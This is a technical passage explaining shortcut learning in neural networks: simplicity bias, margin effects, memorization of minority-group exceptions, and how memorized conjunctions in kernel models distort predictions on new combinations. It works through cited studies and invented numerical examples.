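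Besides size, a feature's simplicity affects how easily a network learns it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary needs to classify with that feature. A "linear" coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. A "5-slab" coordinate alternates between the classes in five bands, so it needs four cuts.

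The researchers trained several kinds of network on data with one linear coordinate and many 5-slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled some coordinates across the test examples to remove those coordinates' link to the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all the slab coordinates at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the linear coordinate was absent, networks learned to use the slab coordinates perfectly from the same number of examples.

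The result was the same for images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where 0 always appeared with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

A network can rely on a simple feature that sometimes fails even when more complex features predict every label. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and included 7-slab coordinates that could predict all of them. The networks did not use the slab coordinates and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they must have memorized many of the examples that the linear coordinate got wrong. Changing the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help, although Shah and colleagues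 point out that this doesn't rule out a fix.

The definition is hard to apply to natural images because nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognize a bird. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets for this reason. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are usually the simple features, but their experiments did not establish this.

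### Skewed data and large margins

So far the spurious feature has had no clear exceptions in the linear example. Suppose now that it points to the wrong label in 5% of the training examples. Only the core feature gets every example right, so gradient descent eventually favours it, but slowly. With a step size of 1, the model gets the aligned examples right after one step and the conflicting ones only after roughly 90. The spurious feature's contribution then settles near $\tfrac12\ln(95/5) \approx 1.47$, while the core feature's grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. The spurious feature's relative influence therefore shrinks very slowly, and some of it remains at any practical stopping point.

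*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) calls this a statistical skew. The unequal group sizes affect the learned weights because training is finite. The paper's other mechanism, geometric skew, persists however long training lasts. It concerns the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. When a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of this solution.

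Nagarajan and colleagues measure geometric skew by comparing two weight sizes, both computed without the spurious feature. The first is the size needed to give all the training examples a margin of 1. The second is the size needed to give only the conflicting examples that margin while still classifying the rest correctly. If the second is much smaller, the smallest weights that fit all the examples use the spurious feature for the majority and fit the conflicting examples separately. If the two sizes are about the same, the spurious feature gets little weight.

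Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this preference for large margins causes shortcut learning in tasks where the core feature determines the label. The core feature is already sufficient in these tasks, as hair colour is for recognizing blond hair, so the shortcut learning can't be explained by the common account that a shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution.

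The test case has a core feature of $\pm 1$, a spurious feature of $\pm 10$ that matches the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. Suppose instead that the spurious feature matches the label in all but one of 1,000 examples. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1, and the squared weights sum to 1. A weight of 0.15 on the spurious feature contributes 1.5 to the margin of each matching example and $-1.5$ to the exception's. Small weights that match the exception's own noise values can add 2.5 to its margin while barely changing the others, and they add only $2.5^2/298 \approx 0.02$ to the sum of squared weights. All the margins are then still about 1 or more, but the squared weights sum to only $0.15^2 + 0.02 \approx 0.04$. Reaching these margins with the core feature therefore takes larger weights, even though that feature predicts every label correctly.

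Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature when that feature is large enough, there are enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions, and fewer than a tenth of the training examples are exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, and their experiment, with about 100 exceptions in 1,000 examples, is roughly at the one-tenth limit. The trained model still behaved as predicted, getting every training example right but scoring below 40% on test data in which 90% of the examples were exceptions.

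They also changed the loss to penalize margins above a target as well as below it. Increasing the margin on aligned examples past the target then no longer lowers the loss, and in the linear task the model learned the core feature. Four such losses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. These are averages over only two runs, but all four losses also helped on celebrity photographs and online comments. One of the four, spectral decoupling, worked in the linear task even though the task violates an assumption in the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, so Puli and colleagues think equal margins better explain why it works.

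The margin argument explains the linear task better than simplicity bias does. A single cut suffices for either feature, so simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense predicts no preference, while the margin argument correctly predicts the shortcut. The slab data, however, seem to favour simplicity. A boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples would use all the coordinates, but the networks used only the linear one. Shah and colleagues prove that a small network does the same on a version of the data with one 3-slab coordinate, even if the classes are much closer together on the linear coordinate than on the slab.

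The conflict is smaller than it looks, because "margin" can mean either a model's score for an example or the example's distance from the boundary. In a linear model, the distance is the score divided by the size of the weights, so smaller weights with the same score mean a larger distance. A network with hidden layers may need much larger weights to compute a slab than a straight cut, so it could keep its weights small and still have a boundary close to the examples. The slab experiments are evidence against the idea that networks maximize distance in the input, but they don't show that the size of the weights has no effect on what networks learn.

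The accounts also concern different stages of training. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias explains what a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the core feature later. Starvation explains this failure when the simple feature predicts every label, because no error is left to correct. When the simple feature has exceptions, the network will keep relying on it only if memorizing the exceptions is easier than learning the core feature.

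### A shortcut next to an XOR rule

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a nonlinear network throughout training. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are the same (exclusive or, XOR), so neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is the spurious feature and equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples.

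Training begins with a very short phase in which each unit's weight on the third value takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the unit pushes the prediction toward the shortcut from then on. In the next phase, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The XOR component also grows at a proportional rate, but its extra push at each step is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction on typical inputs is the third value.

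Although most of the training time remains, the network does not go on to learn XOR, for two reasons. First, the margins on aligned examples are now large, so those examples produce very little gradient, as in the linear calculation. Second, a ReLU unit can respond to the combination of the first two values only if they sometimes determine whether the unit is on or off. Once the weight on the third value dominates, that value determines this almost alone. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR component's growth becomes exponentially small as the shortcut weight increases. For large $d$, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

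The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of conflicting examples must approach zero as $d$ grows. If $\lambda$ is constant, the shortcut weight eventually stops growing. With 10% conflicting examples, this happens when the average margin due to the shortcut reaches $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. The suppression then weakens, and in simulations with a large enough $\lambda$ the network learned XOR. Some units specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut, and the network never fully unlearned the shortcut.

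For a simplified model of a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR component grows from there:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This gives 0.40 for 10% conflicting examples and 0.09 for 1%. If the XOR component starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1% as with 10%. An undertrained network may therefore look the same as one that will never learn the rule.

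This affects two of the remedies in a later section. Retraining only the last layer assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. The simulations with a larger $\lambda$ support that assumption, but under the theorem's conditions there would be almost no XOR component to reweight. Just Train Twice uses a first model's errors to find the conflicting examples, so the first model has to train long enough to learn the shortcut. If it stops before the end of the exponential phase, its errors may have little to do with the shortcut.

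In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on images of coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut and the digit as the core feature. Here too, the networks learned the shortcut rapidly, and the core feature became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while smaller batches reduced it. Their theory attributes the effect of batch size to randomness in the gradient, but it assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features.

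### Where the shortcut is in the network

If a shortcut were confined to one layer, repairing that layer would be enough. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way in four image architectures, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on "skewed" data, which contained a shortcut, and the others on clean data, where the same cue didn't predict the label. They measured the error on clean test images. The datasets were Waterbirds, celebrity photographs, and small photographs with a digit watermark in the corner that indicated the class.

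With the strongest and most common watermark, ResNet-18's error rate was 4.3% after training on clean data and 25.3% after training on skewed data. To see which blocks made the shortcut available to the rest of the network, the researchers trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data, moving the dividing line one block at a time. Most of the 21-point increase came from the middle of the network, with 26% of it from the third block and 46% from the fourth. The final layer contributed almost none. In the celebrity photographs, where the shortcut was gender, the fifth block contributed most. No single block accounted for the whole increase in any reported experiment.

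Tsoy and Konstantinov also did the reverse, training the early blocks on skewed data and the later ones on clean data, to measure how much of the core features the early blocks had lost. When only the final layer had clean training, 76% of the increase disappeared. They describe this as the deep layers forgetting core features. But the first five blocks, despite their skewed training, must still have contained most of the information that a clean final layer needed. This result is closer to the XOR simulations in which the network learned both features than to the theorem. These networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a network without that preparation might retain less.

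### How the failure appears in test results

A network that has learned nothing useful about a two-class task scores about 50% on both aligned and conflicting examples. One that has learned a shortcut scores high on aligned examples but can fall well below 50% on conflicting ones, because there the shortcut predicts the wrong class. Puli and colleagues' linear model scored about 90% on aligned examples and 30% on conflicting ones. On a random split with 90% aligned examples, it would average $0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 30 = 84\%$. With the proportions reversed, it would score 36%.

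The way a tester breaks the correlation affects the result. If the tester shuffles the spurious feature, as Shah and colleagues did, half of the examples still get a value that matches their label by chance. A model that uses only that feature gets this half right and the other half wrong, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Scoring the two halves separately would reveal that the model relies on the feature, because it would get 100% on one half and 0% on the other.

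A model that scores above 50% on conflicting examples may still be using both features. The standard Waterbirds network scored above 50% even on its worst group, and its reliance on the background was visible only in the gap between that score and its average accuracy.

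## How memorizing the exceptions keeps a shortcut in place

The standard Waterbirds network classified all of its training images correctly, including the 56 that contradict the rule "land means landbird" by showing a waterbird on land. In the two-weight model of cows and camels, a single cow on sand was enough to remove the shortcut. But a large network can fit an exception through details that no other image shares, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one bird, and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

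### A minimum-norm example

The following invented example gives every training example one such detail, a private feature that is zero for all the others. The spurious feature has size 1, the core feature has size 0.25 and each private feature has size 2. The model is linear and has to output exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying each example's equation by its label gives

$$0.25\,w_c + w_s + 2p_i = 1 \ \text{ (aligned)}, \qquad 0.25\,w_c - w_s + 2p_i = 1 \ \text{ (conflicting)},$$

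where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weights on the core and spurious features, and $p_i$ is the weight on example $i$'s private feature, times its label. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest $w_c^2 + w_s^2 + \sum_i p_i^2$.

Suppose that 10 of 100 examples are conflicting. Fitting all 100 with the core feature takes a weight of 4, whose square is 16. A weight of 1 on the spurious feature fits the 90 aligned examples but gives $-1$ for the other 10. Each of those needs another 2 from its private feature, which takes a weight of 1. The squares sum to $1 + 10 = 11$, so the shortcut with ten memorized exceptions has a smaller sum of squared weights than the core rule. With 30 exceptions the sum would be 31, and the core rule's would be smaller. The minimum-norm solution mixes the two strategies, with a sum of about 6 for 10 exceptions, but the number of exceptions affects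 it similarly.

| Training examples | Core weight | Spurious weight | Output on a new aligned example | Output on a new conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 aligned, 10 conflicting | 1.50 | 0.48 | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| 70 aligned, 30 conflicting | 2.28 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 10 aligned, 10 conflicting | 0.95 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 900 aligned, 100 conflicting | 3.40 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
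| 90 aligned, 10 conflicting, no private features | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs in the table are again multiplied by the label, so a negative number means a wrong answer. All five models fit their training data perfectly. On a new example the private weights contribute nothing, so the output depends only on the core and spurious features. In the first row, these contribute about 0.375 and $-0.480$ on a conflicting example, so the model gets it wrong. The model gets such an example right when at least 13 of the 100 training examples are exceptions.

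The model in the fourth row has the same share of exceptions as the one in the first, but it classifies new conflicting examples correctly. The core feature has no noise here, so the core rule's weights stay the same size however many examples there are, while each additional exception requires another private weight. The size of the private features also matters. If they were 0.5 instead of 2, memorizing one exception on top of the shortcut would add 16 to the sum, as much as the whole core rule.

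The first model might not even score worse on a random test split. Its mean squared error on new examples, 10% of them conflicting, is 0.141, compared with 0.152 for the same model trained without the spurious feature. Yet the model trained without that feature classifies every new example correctly, while the first model gets only 90% right. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a more general trade-off of this kind, in which relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss when the test data come from the training distribution.

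### Larger models and the worst group

If memorization protects the shortcut, models with more room to memorize should do worse on conflicting examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size well past the point where the model fits all its training data. Under ordinary training, size hardly mattered because the worst group did badly throughout, with error above 50% at every size on the celebrity photographs and about 44% on Waterbirds.

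Size did matter once the researchers reweighted the loss so that every group counted equally. On the celebrity photographs, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group test error above 60%. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained a linear classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 of these combinations. Among models with zero training error, the lowest was 42.4%. Average test error fell as size increased on both datasets.

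A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so if it relies on a shortcut, it has a large training error on the groups that reweighting emphasizes. A large model can memorize the exceptions and reduce that error to zero, so giving those groups more weight has no effect. The logistic loss never reaches zero, but reweighting still doesn't change the max-margin solution of a linear model.

Deleting aligned examples, however, changes the solution, as the third row of the table shows. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest and trained large models on what was left, which for the celebrity photographs was 3.4% of the data. The worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network, and the average error was 11.1%, compared with 11.3%. This suggests that large models don't fail on rare groups simply for lack of data, since this training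 set had no more examples of the rare group and far fewer of everything else.

Their simulations isolate the cause better than their experiments with photographs. When the data had 3,000 points, 90% of them aligned, and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, large models again had higher worst-group error (about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model). When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equally large, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

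Because the core feature is noisy in these simulations, a model that relies on it also has to memorize some examples, and their number grows with the size of the whole dataset. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions, so the share of exceptions matters here, unlike in the table. Sagawa and colleagues prove for a linear version that a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, but the proof applies only when fewer than one example in 2,000 is an exception, far below the 10% in the simulations. They also note that a shortcut might instead win because an accurate core rule needs larger weights, which is the case in the invented example.

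Large size hurts these models because it lets them fit every training example, which a strong enough penalty on the weights prevents. With such a penalty, large reweighted models did much better on the worst group, though a small model still did best on the celebrity photographs.

### Removing the means to memorize

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) kept the shortcut fixed and instead removed the details unique to each example. Their inputs had a core feature, a spurious feature that matched the label in 90% of training examples, and random noise that differed from example to example. They made the spurious feature five times as strong as the core feature, so the model learned it first in every case.

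Without the noise, the model got the aligned examples right and then had only the conflicting ones left to fit. It could fit those only by using the core feature, so the decision boundary moved to that feature and the model also did well on new conflicting examples. With the noise, the model fitted the conflicting training examples through their noise values. The training loss again went to zero, but the boundary did not move. Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do not always cause poor generalization by themselves, and that the harm comes from their combination with memorization.

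They also prove a version of this for linear models. As the dataset grows, predictions on new examples follow the core feature if there is no noise, and the spurious feature if there is enough noise. They state the theorem for any majority above 50.1%, but the last step of the proof uses the theorem by Puli and colleagues, which covers only data where fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions. It is safer to rely on the result only within that narrower range.

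A shortcut can also persist without memorization. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, every training step used fresh examples, so the network had nothing to memorize, but it still never learned the rule when the exceptions were rare enough.

Self-influence scores provide evidence that ordinary networks memorize exceptions. An example's score is the model's predicted probability of the right label when the example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it isn't. The equivalent in the linear example is the change in the output on an example when it is left out of training. The output drops from 1 to about $-0.15$ for one of the 10 conflicting examples, but only to 0.85 for an aligned example. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues found higher scores for the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, than for the majority groups. They estimated the scores with an approximation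 because retraining the network once per image would take too much computation. Their proposed remedy, memorization-aware training, lowered the scores and made them more even across groups.

Networks can also store details that have no relation to the label. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) put a border of random noise around each training image and later showed the trained model only the noise. The noise had no relation to the picture's content, but the model's output could still correlate with the right label because the model had stored which noise went with which label. Their theory, which covers two kinds of kernel model, predicts that this effect weakens as a model generalizes better, and they found the same in experiments with several types of neural network. The private features in the linear example are therefore more realistic than they may seem.

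### Tracing the exceptions to a few neurons

If a network stores its exceptions separately from its general rule, removing the right neurons should affect the exceptions and little else. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. It treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron and set to zero the one to three neurons with the largest weights or the largest gradients. Zeroing those with the largest gradients changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups.

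Removing the three neurons with the largest weights changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points, but test accuracy on the same group by only 0.3. This difference would make sense if those neurons held details of particular training images. But the group has just 56 training images, so 10.7 points is only six images. For landbirds on water, removing the same neurons changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2, which doesn't fit the pattern.

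This network had not memorized most of its exceptions. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and 69.6% on waterbirds on land, compared with over 97% on both majority groups. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which may have favoured one from before the network had fitted the minority images. Most of its test error was already present in training, so memorization can explain only part of its failure.

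After ordinary training, You et al. then trained the network further. They repeatedly made a copy of it without the 0.01% of neurons that had the largest weights or gradients. They trained the full network to match its representation of an image to the copy's representation of a differently cropped or rotated version of that image, while still learning the labels. The idea is that the network can't match its copy on an image that only the missing neurons recognize.

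| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Largest gradients removed | Largest weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, celebrity photographs | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, celebrity photographs | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The gains, averaged over ten runs, are large, but it is less clear that they come from removing memorization. The method also implicitly rebalances the loss, according to You and colleagues, because the network and its copy differ most on unusual images, and emphasizing unusual images is itself a remedy. A copy with random neurons removed would be the natural control. The gains also depended heavily on the details of the training. On Waterbirds, replacing the squared-error loss on the labels with cross-entropy reduced the gain from 16.9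 points to 7.3, and starting the second stage ten epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the data) reduced it to 1.9.

### When memorization helps

Still, models sometimes need to memorize. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* builds on a 2020 argument by Vitaly Feldman, who noted that many real datasets have a long tail of subtypes that occur only a few times. Suppose a single training photograph shows a rare breed of cow that looks rather like a camel. The training data doesn't show whether the picture is mislabelled or the only example of a real subtype. If it's a real subtype, the model has to fit that one picture to get other pictures of the breed right. A model that didn't fit any such pictures would do badly on all the rare subtypes, which together can make up a considerable share of the test data.

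Feldman's argument concerns test examples that resemble a memorized one, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data* extends it to new combinations. Suppose the label is the sum of three symbols' values, and a linear model has already learned the values of the ordinary digits from common examples. If a training example contains a 2, a 3 and an unfamiliar symbol, and its label is 12, the unfamiliar symbol must be worth 7. If the model learns from another example that a second unfamiliar symbol is worth 4, it can add the two correctly without having seen them together. The paper proves that the minimum-norm solution recovers most rare features this way, because most examples contain at most one of them. If the labels are noisy, each rare feature seen only once adds an error of about the size of the noise.

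The experiments trained networks to add the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten characters from other alphabets each appeared in exactly one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and summed the results had a test loss of 0.18 when nothing stopped it from memorizing, and 2.87 with a strong penalty on its weights. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer onward had a loss of about 23 in both cases. If the loss is mean squared error, as in the theoretical part, the typical errors are about 0.4, 1.7 and nearly 5.

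The penalty may have impaired more than memorization, so the comparison does not fully isolate memorization's effect. The test also reused the training images of the characters, so it shows that the separate networks could combine stored images, but not that they would recognize the same character in someone else's handwriting.

Memorization helped in these experiments because the memorized character appeared in the test with the same value. The leaves behind one waterbird don't appear again, or if they do, they don't help identify the bird. Where the model can store what it memorizes also matters. If the example with the unfamiliar symbol also had a feature of equal size that appeared in no other example, that feature would take half of the symbol's value, and every new sum with that symbol would be too small, as in a memorization leak. The architecture also has to keep the parts separate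 enough for the model to reuse them.

The rule that the model has learned for everything else matters at least as much. Bayat and colleagues show this by fitting a curve to noisy points. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used those features only to fit the noise in the labels, so its predictions between the points remained good. When the features were ten times as strong, the model learned only part of the curve and memorized the rest. Without these features, it had to bend the curve through every noisy point, which was worse still. All three models had a training loss below $10^{-6}$. Memorizing exceptions can therefore be harmless if the model has learned the correct rule, but if it has learned a shortcut, memorization removes the errors that would have exposed it.

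### Recognizing memorized exceptions

The overall training loss can't distinguish these cases, but accuracy by group can if it is measured on both the training and test sets. Memorized exceptions show up as near-perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy on the same minority group. The wide networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified every blond man in the training set correctly but got more than 60% of new ones wrong. The narrowest network's worst-group error was 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set, so its training error was much closer to its test error.

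Low accuracy on the minority group in both training and testing means the network has neither learned the rule for that group nor memorized its examples, as with the landbirds on water in the neuron experiment (47.8% in training, 35.7% in testing). With longer training, the network may do either. It's best to measure the final checkpoint too, since choosing an earlier one for its worst-group accuracy can hide memorization that appears later.

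A gap between training and test accuracy can also come from ordinary overfitting, which tends to be worse in small groups whether or not there is a shortcut. One check is to train on equally small samples of every group. If the shortcut causes the gap on the minority group, the gap should shrink even though that group has no more examples than before. This happened when Sagawa and colleagues removed most of the aligned photographs. With two classes, test accuracy well below 50% is a further sign of a shortcut.

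## How memorized combinations distort predictions on new ones

In the linear example, each private feature belonged to a single training image. A network can also store a combination of parts, such as a 3 next to a 0, which appears in every image of those two digits but not in an image of a 3 next to a 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out how much storing such combinations distorts predictions on new ones.

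The main example is a task called symbolic addition. Nine symbols have hidden values from −4 to 4. The model sees two symbols and has to output the sum of their values. Nothing about a symbol indicates its value, so the model has to learn the values from examples. A model that has learned all nine values can add any pair, including pairs that never occurred in training.

### Kernel models and salience

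The theory concerns kernel models. Their fixed representation turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and training adjusts only the readout, the weight on each number. Gradient descent from zero then finds the minimum-norm solution. The prediction of such a model is also a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x'),$$

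where $a_i$ is a coefficient that training assigns to example $i$. Two representations that produce the same similarities therefore lead to the same predictions, however different their individual numbers are.

An ordinary network's internal representation sometimes changes only slightly during training. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes this as the lazy regime, in which a network behaves approximately like a kernel model, and lists large width as one way to reach it. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, by contrast, the network adapts its representation to the task.

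Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They call such a representation compositionally structured. The simplest one has a separate on-off unit for each symbol in each position. The pair (3, 0) is then as similar to (3, 4) as it is to (3, −2), because it shares only the 3 with each. If the symbols for 3 and 4 looked alike, a model could guess the value of one from the other without combining anything. The assumption rules this out. It still holds after such inputs pass through very wide layers with random weights.

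With two components there are only three similarities to keep track of: $\kappa_0$ for pairs with nothing in common, $\kappa_1$ for pairs that share one component and $\kappa_2$ for identical pairs. Salience expresses them as shares of the representation. The salience of a single component is

$$S(1;2) = \frac{\kappa_1-\kappa_0}{\kappa_2-\kappa_0},$$

and the conjunction of both components gets the rest, so that $2\,S(1;2) + S(2;2) = 1$. If the three similarities are 0, 0.4 and 1, each component has a salience of 0.4 and their conjunction has 0.2. The on-off units have a component salience of 0.5, which leaves nothing for the conjunction.

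### What the model adds up

The pair (3, 4) is absent from training, so each training example shares only the 3, only the 4 or neither symbol with it. Every example contributes $\kappa_0$ times its coefficient to the prediction, and these contributions add up to the same constant for every new pair. Examples with a 3 in first position contribute an additional $\kappa_1-\kappa_0$ times their coefficient, and the sum of these extra contributions depends only on the 3. Likewise, the extra contributions from examples with a 4 in second position depend only on the 4. The prediction for a new pair is therefore a number for the first symbol plus a number for the second, with the constant included in one of them.

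If the pair did occur in training, one example shares both symbols, which adds a third number specific to the pair. So

$$f(z_1,z_2) = \begin{cases} f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2) & \text{for a training pair,}\\ f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2) & \text{for a new pair.}\end{cases}$$

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity, and they prove it for any number of components. With three or more components, the model also adds the numbers for any smaller conjunctions that a new input shares with training examples.

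The term $f_{12}$ lets the model fit any labels on the training pairs, even labels that follow no rule. The term is missing on a new pair, so the prediction is right only if $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the correct answer without it.

### Deriving the leak

Addition is the ideal task for such a model because the correct answer is a sum of one number per symbol. But training may not put the full value of each symbol into $f_1$ and $f_2$.

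*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) uses a change of coordinates to give an equivalent description of the representation, with one unit for each symbol in each position, one for each pair and one that is always on. A unit's squared size is the salience of whatever it represents. To contribute an amount $c$ to the output, a unit of size $\sqrt S$ needs a weight of $c/\sqrt S$, which adds $c^2/S$ to the sum of squared weights.

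Suppose that every training pair contains a 0. That is 17 of the 81 possible pairs, and leaves 64 for testing. The positive and negative values cancel, so the zeros themselves contribute nothing. For the training pair (3, 0), the unit for 3 contributes some amount $c$, and the unit for the pair has to supply the remaining $3-c$. Together they add

$$\frac{c^2}{S(1;2)} + \frac{(3-c)^2}{S(2;2)}$$

to the sum of squares. With saliences of 0.4 and 0.2, leaving everything to the symbol ($c=3$) would cost 22.5. The minimum is 15, at $c=2$. The symbol and the pair divide the value in proportion to their saliences, so the symbol gets two thirds and the pair one third.

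The model splits its answer for (0, 4) in the same way, assigning about 2.67 to the symbol 4 and 1.33 to the pair. It gets both training answers exactly right. For 3 + 4, it adds 2 and 2.67 and outputs 4.67 instead of 7. The missing 2.33 is what it assigned to the pairs (3, 0) and (0, 4), which don't appear in the new input.

The similarity formula gives the same result. Training assigns a coefficient of 5 to the example (3, 0) and 6.67 to (0, 4), and the new pair has a similarity of 0.4 to each. Its similarity is 0 to the training examples that have non-zero coefficients but share neither of its symbols, so these add nothing to the output. The output is $0.4\times5 + 0.4\times6.67 = 4.67$.

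Now suppose that training includes every pair containing −1, 0 or 1. The 3 appears in first position with three different partners. The model can use a single weight on the 3 for all of them, but to memorize them it needs a separate weight for each. With $p$ such partners, the amount to minimize becomes

$$\frac{c^2}{S(1;2)} + p\,\frac{(3-c)^2}{S(2;2)}.$$

The minimum is at $c = 3m$. Writing $S$ for $S(1;2)$ and replacing $S(2;2)$ with $1-2S$ gives the formula that Lippl and Stachenfeld prove for this family of tasks:

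$$f(v_1,v_2) = m\,(v_1+v_2), \qquad m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of symbols that appear in every possible pairing during training. For $S=0.4$, $m$ is 2/3 when $p=1$ and 0.857 when $p=3$. With $p=3$, the model's answer to 3 + 4 rises to 6.0. Getting within 5% of the right answer would take ten such symbols, so the set would need more than nine.

The formula requires the values of all the symbols to average zero, and those of the $p$ symbols to average zero too. Otherwise the model may add a constant error to the proportional one. Under those conditions, only $p$ and the salience matter, so it makes no difference whether the fully paired symbols are −4 and 4, with all the test values between them, or −1 and 1, which forces the model to extrapolate. Repeating the training pairs would not help either, because the model already fits them exactly and more copies of (3, 0)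 would not change which weights have the smallest sum of squares.

If the conjunction has no salience, $m$ is 1 and the leak disappears. But the model then has no $f_{12}$, so it can fit its training data only if each label is a sum of one number per component.

### A leak and a shortcut together

A leak can occur in the same prediction as a shortcut. Suppose that training covers cows on grass, camels on grass and camels on sand, but no cows on sand. The model has to output $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels. Lippl and Stachenfeld solve a task of this form, assuming that pairs with nothing in common have zero similarity, and find an output of

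$$\frac{2S^2}{1-2S^2}$$

on the missing combination. With $S=0.4$, that is 0.47 for a cow on sand, instead of 1.

The cow's shape contributes about 0.64 to this. It contributes less than 1 because of the leak, which gave some of the credit for the cows in training to the pairing of cow and grass. The sand contributes $-0.17$ because it appeared only with camels. If $S$ were 0.5, shape would contribute 1 and sand would contribute 0. In this example, the model uses the background only because it can memorize camels on grass, the training combination that contradicts the background shortcut. Large networks similarly kept a shortcut by memorizing individual exceptions.

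### Depth and lookup tables

The salience of the conjunction depends on the network, and for random ReLU layers it grows with depth. If the similarities are rescaled so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1, a very wide random ReLU layer changes a similarity $u$ to

$$u + \frac{\sqrt{1-u^2} - u\arccos u}{\pi}.$$

The values in the next table come from applying this repeatedly to the representation with on-off units and then using the formula for $m$. Only the readout after the last layer is trained.

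| Random layers | Similarity, nothing shared | Similarity, one symbol shared | $S(1;2)$ | $S(2;2)$ | Answer to 3 + 4, $p=1$ | Answer to 3 + 4, $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 6.28 |
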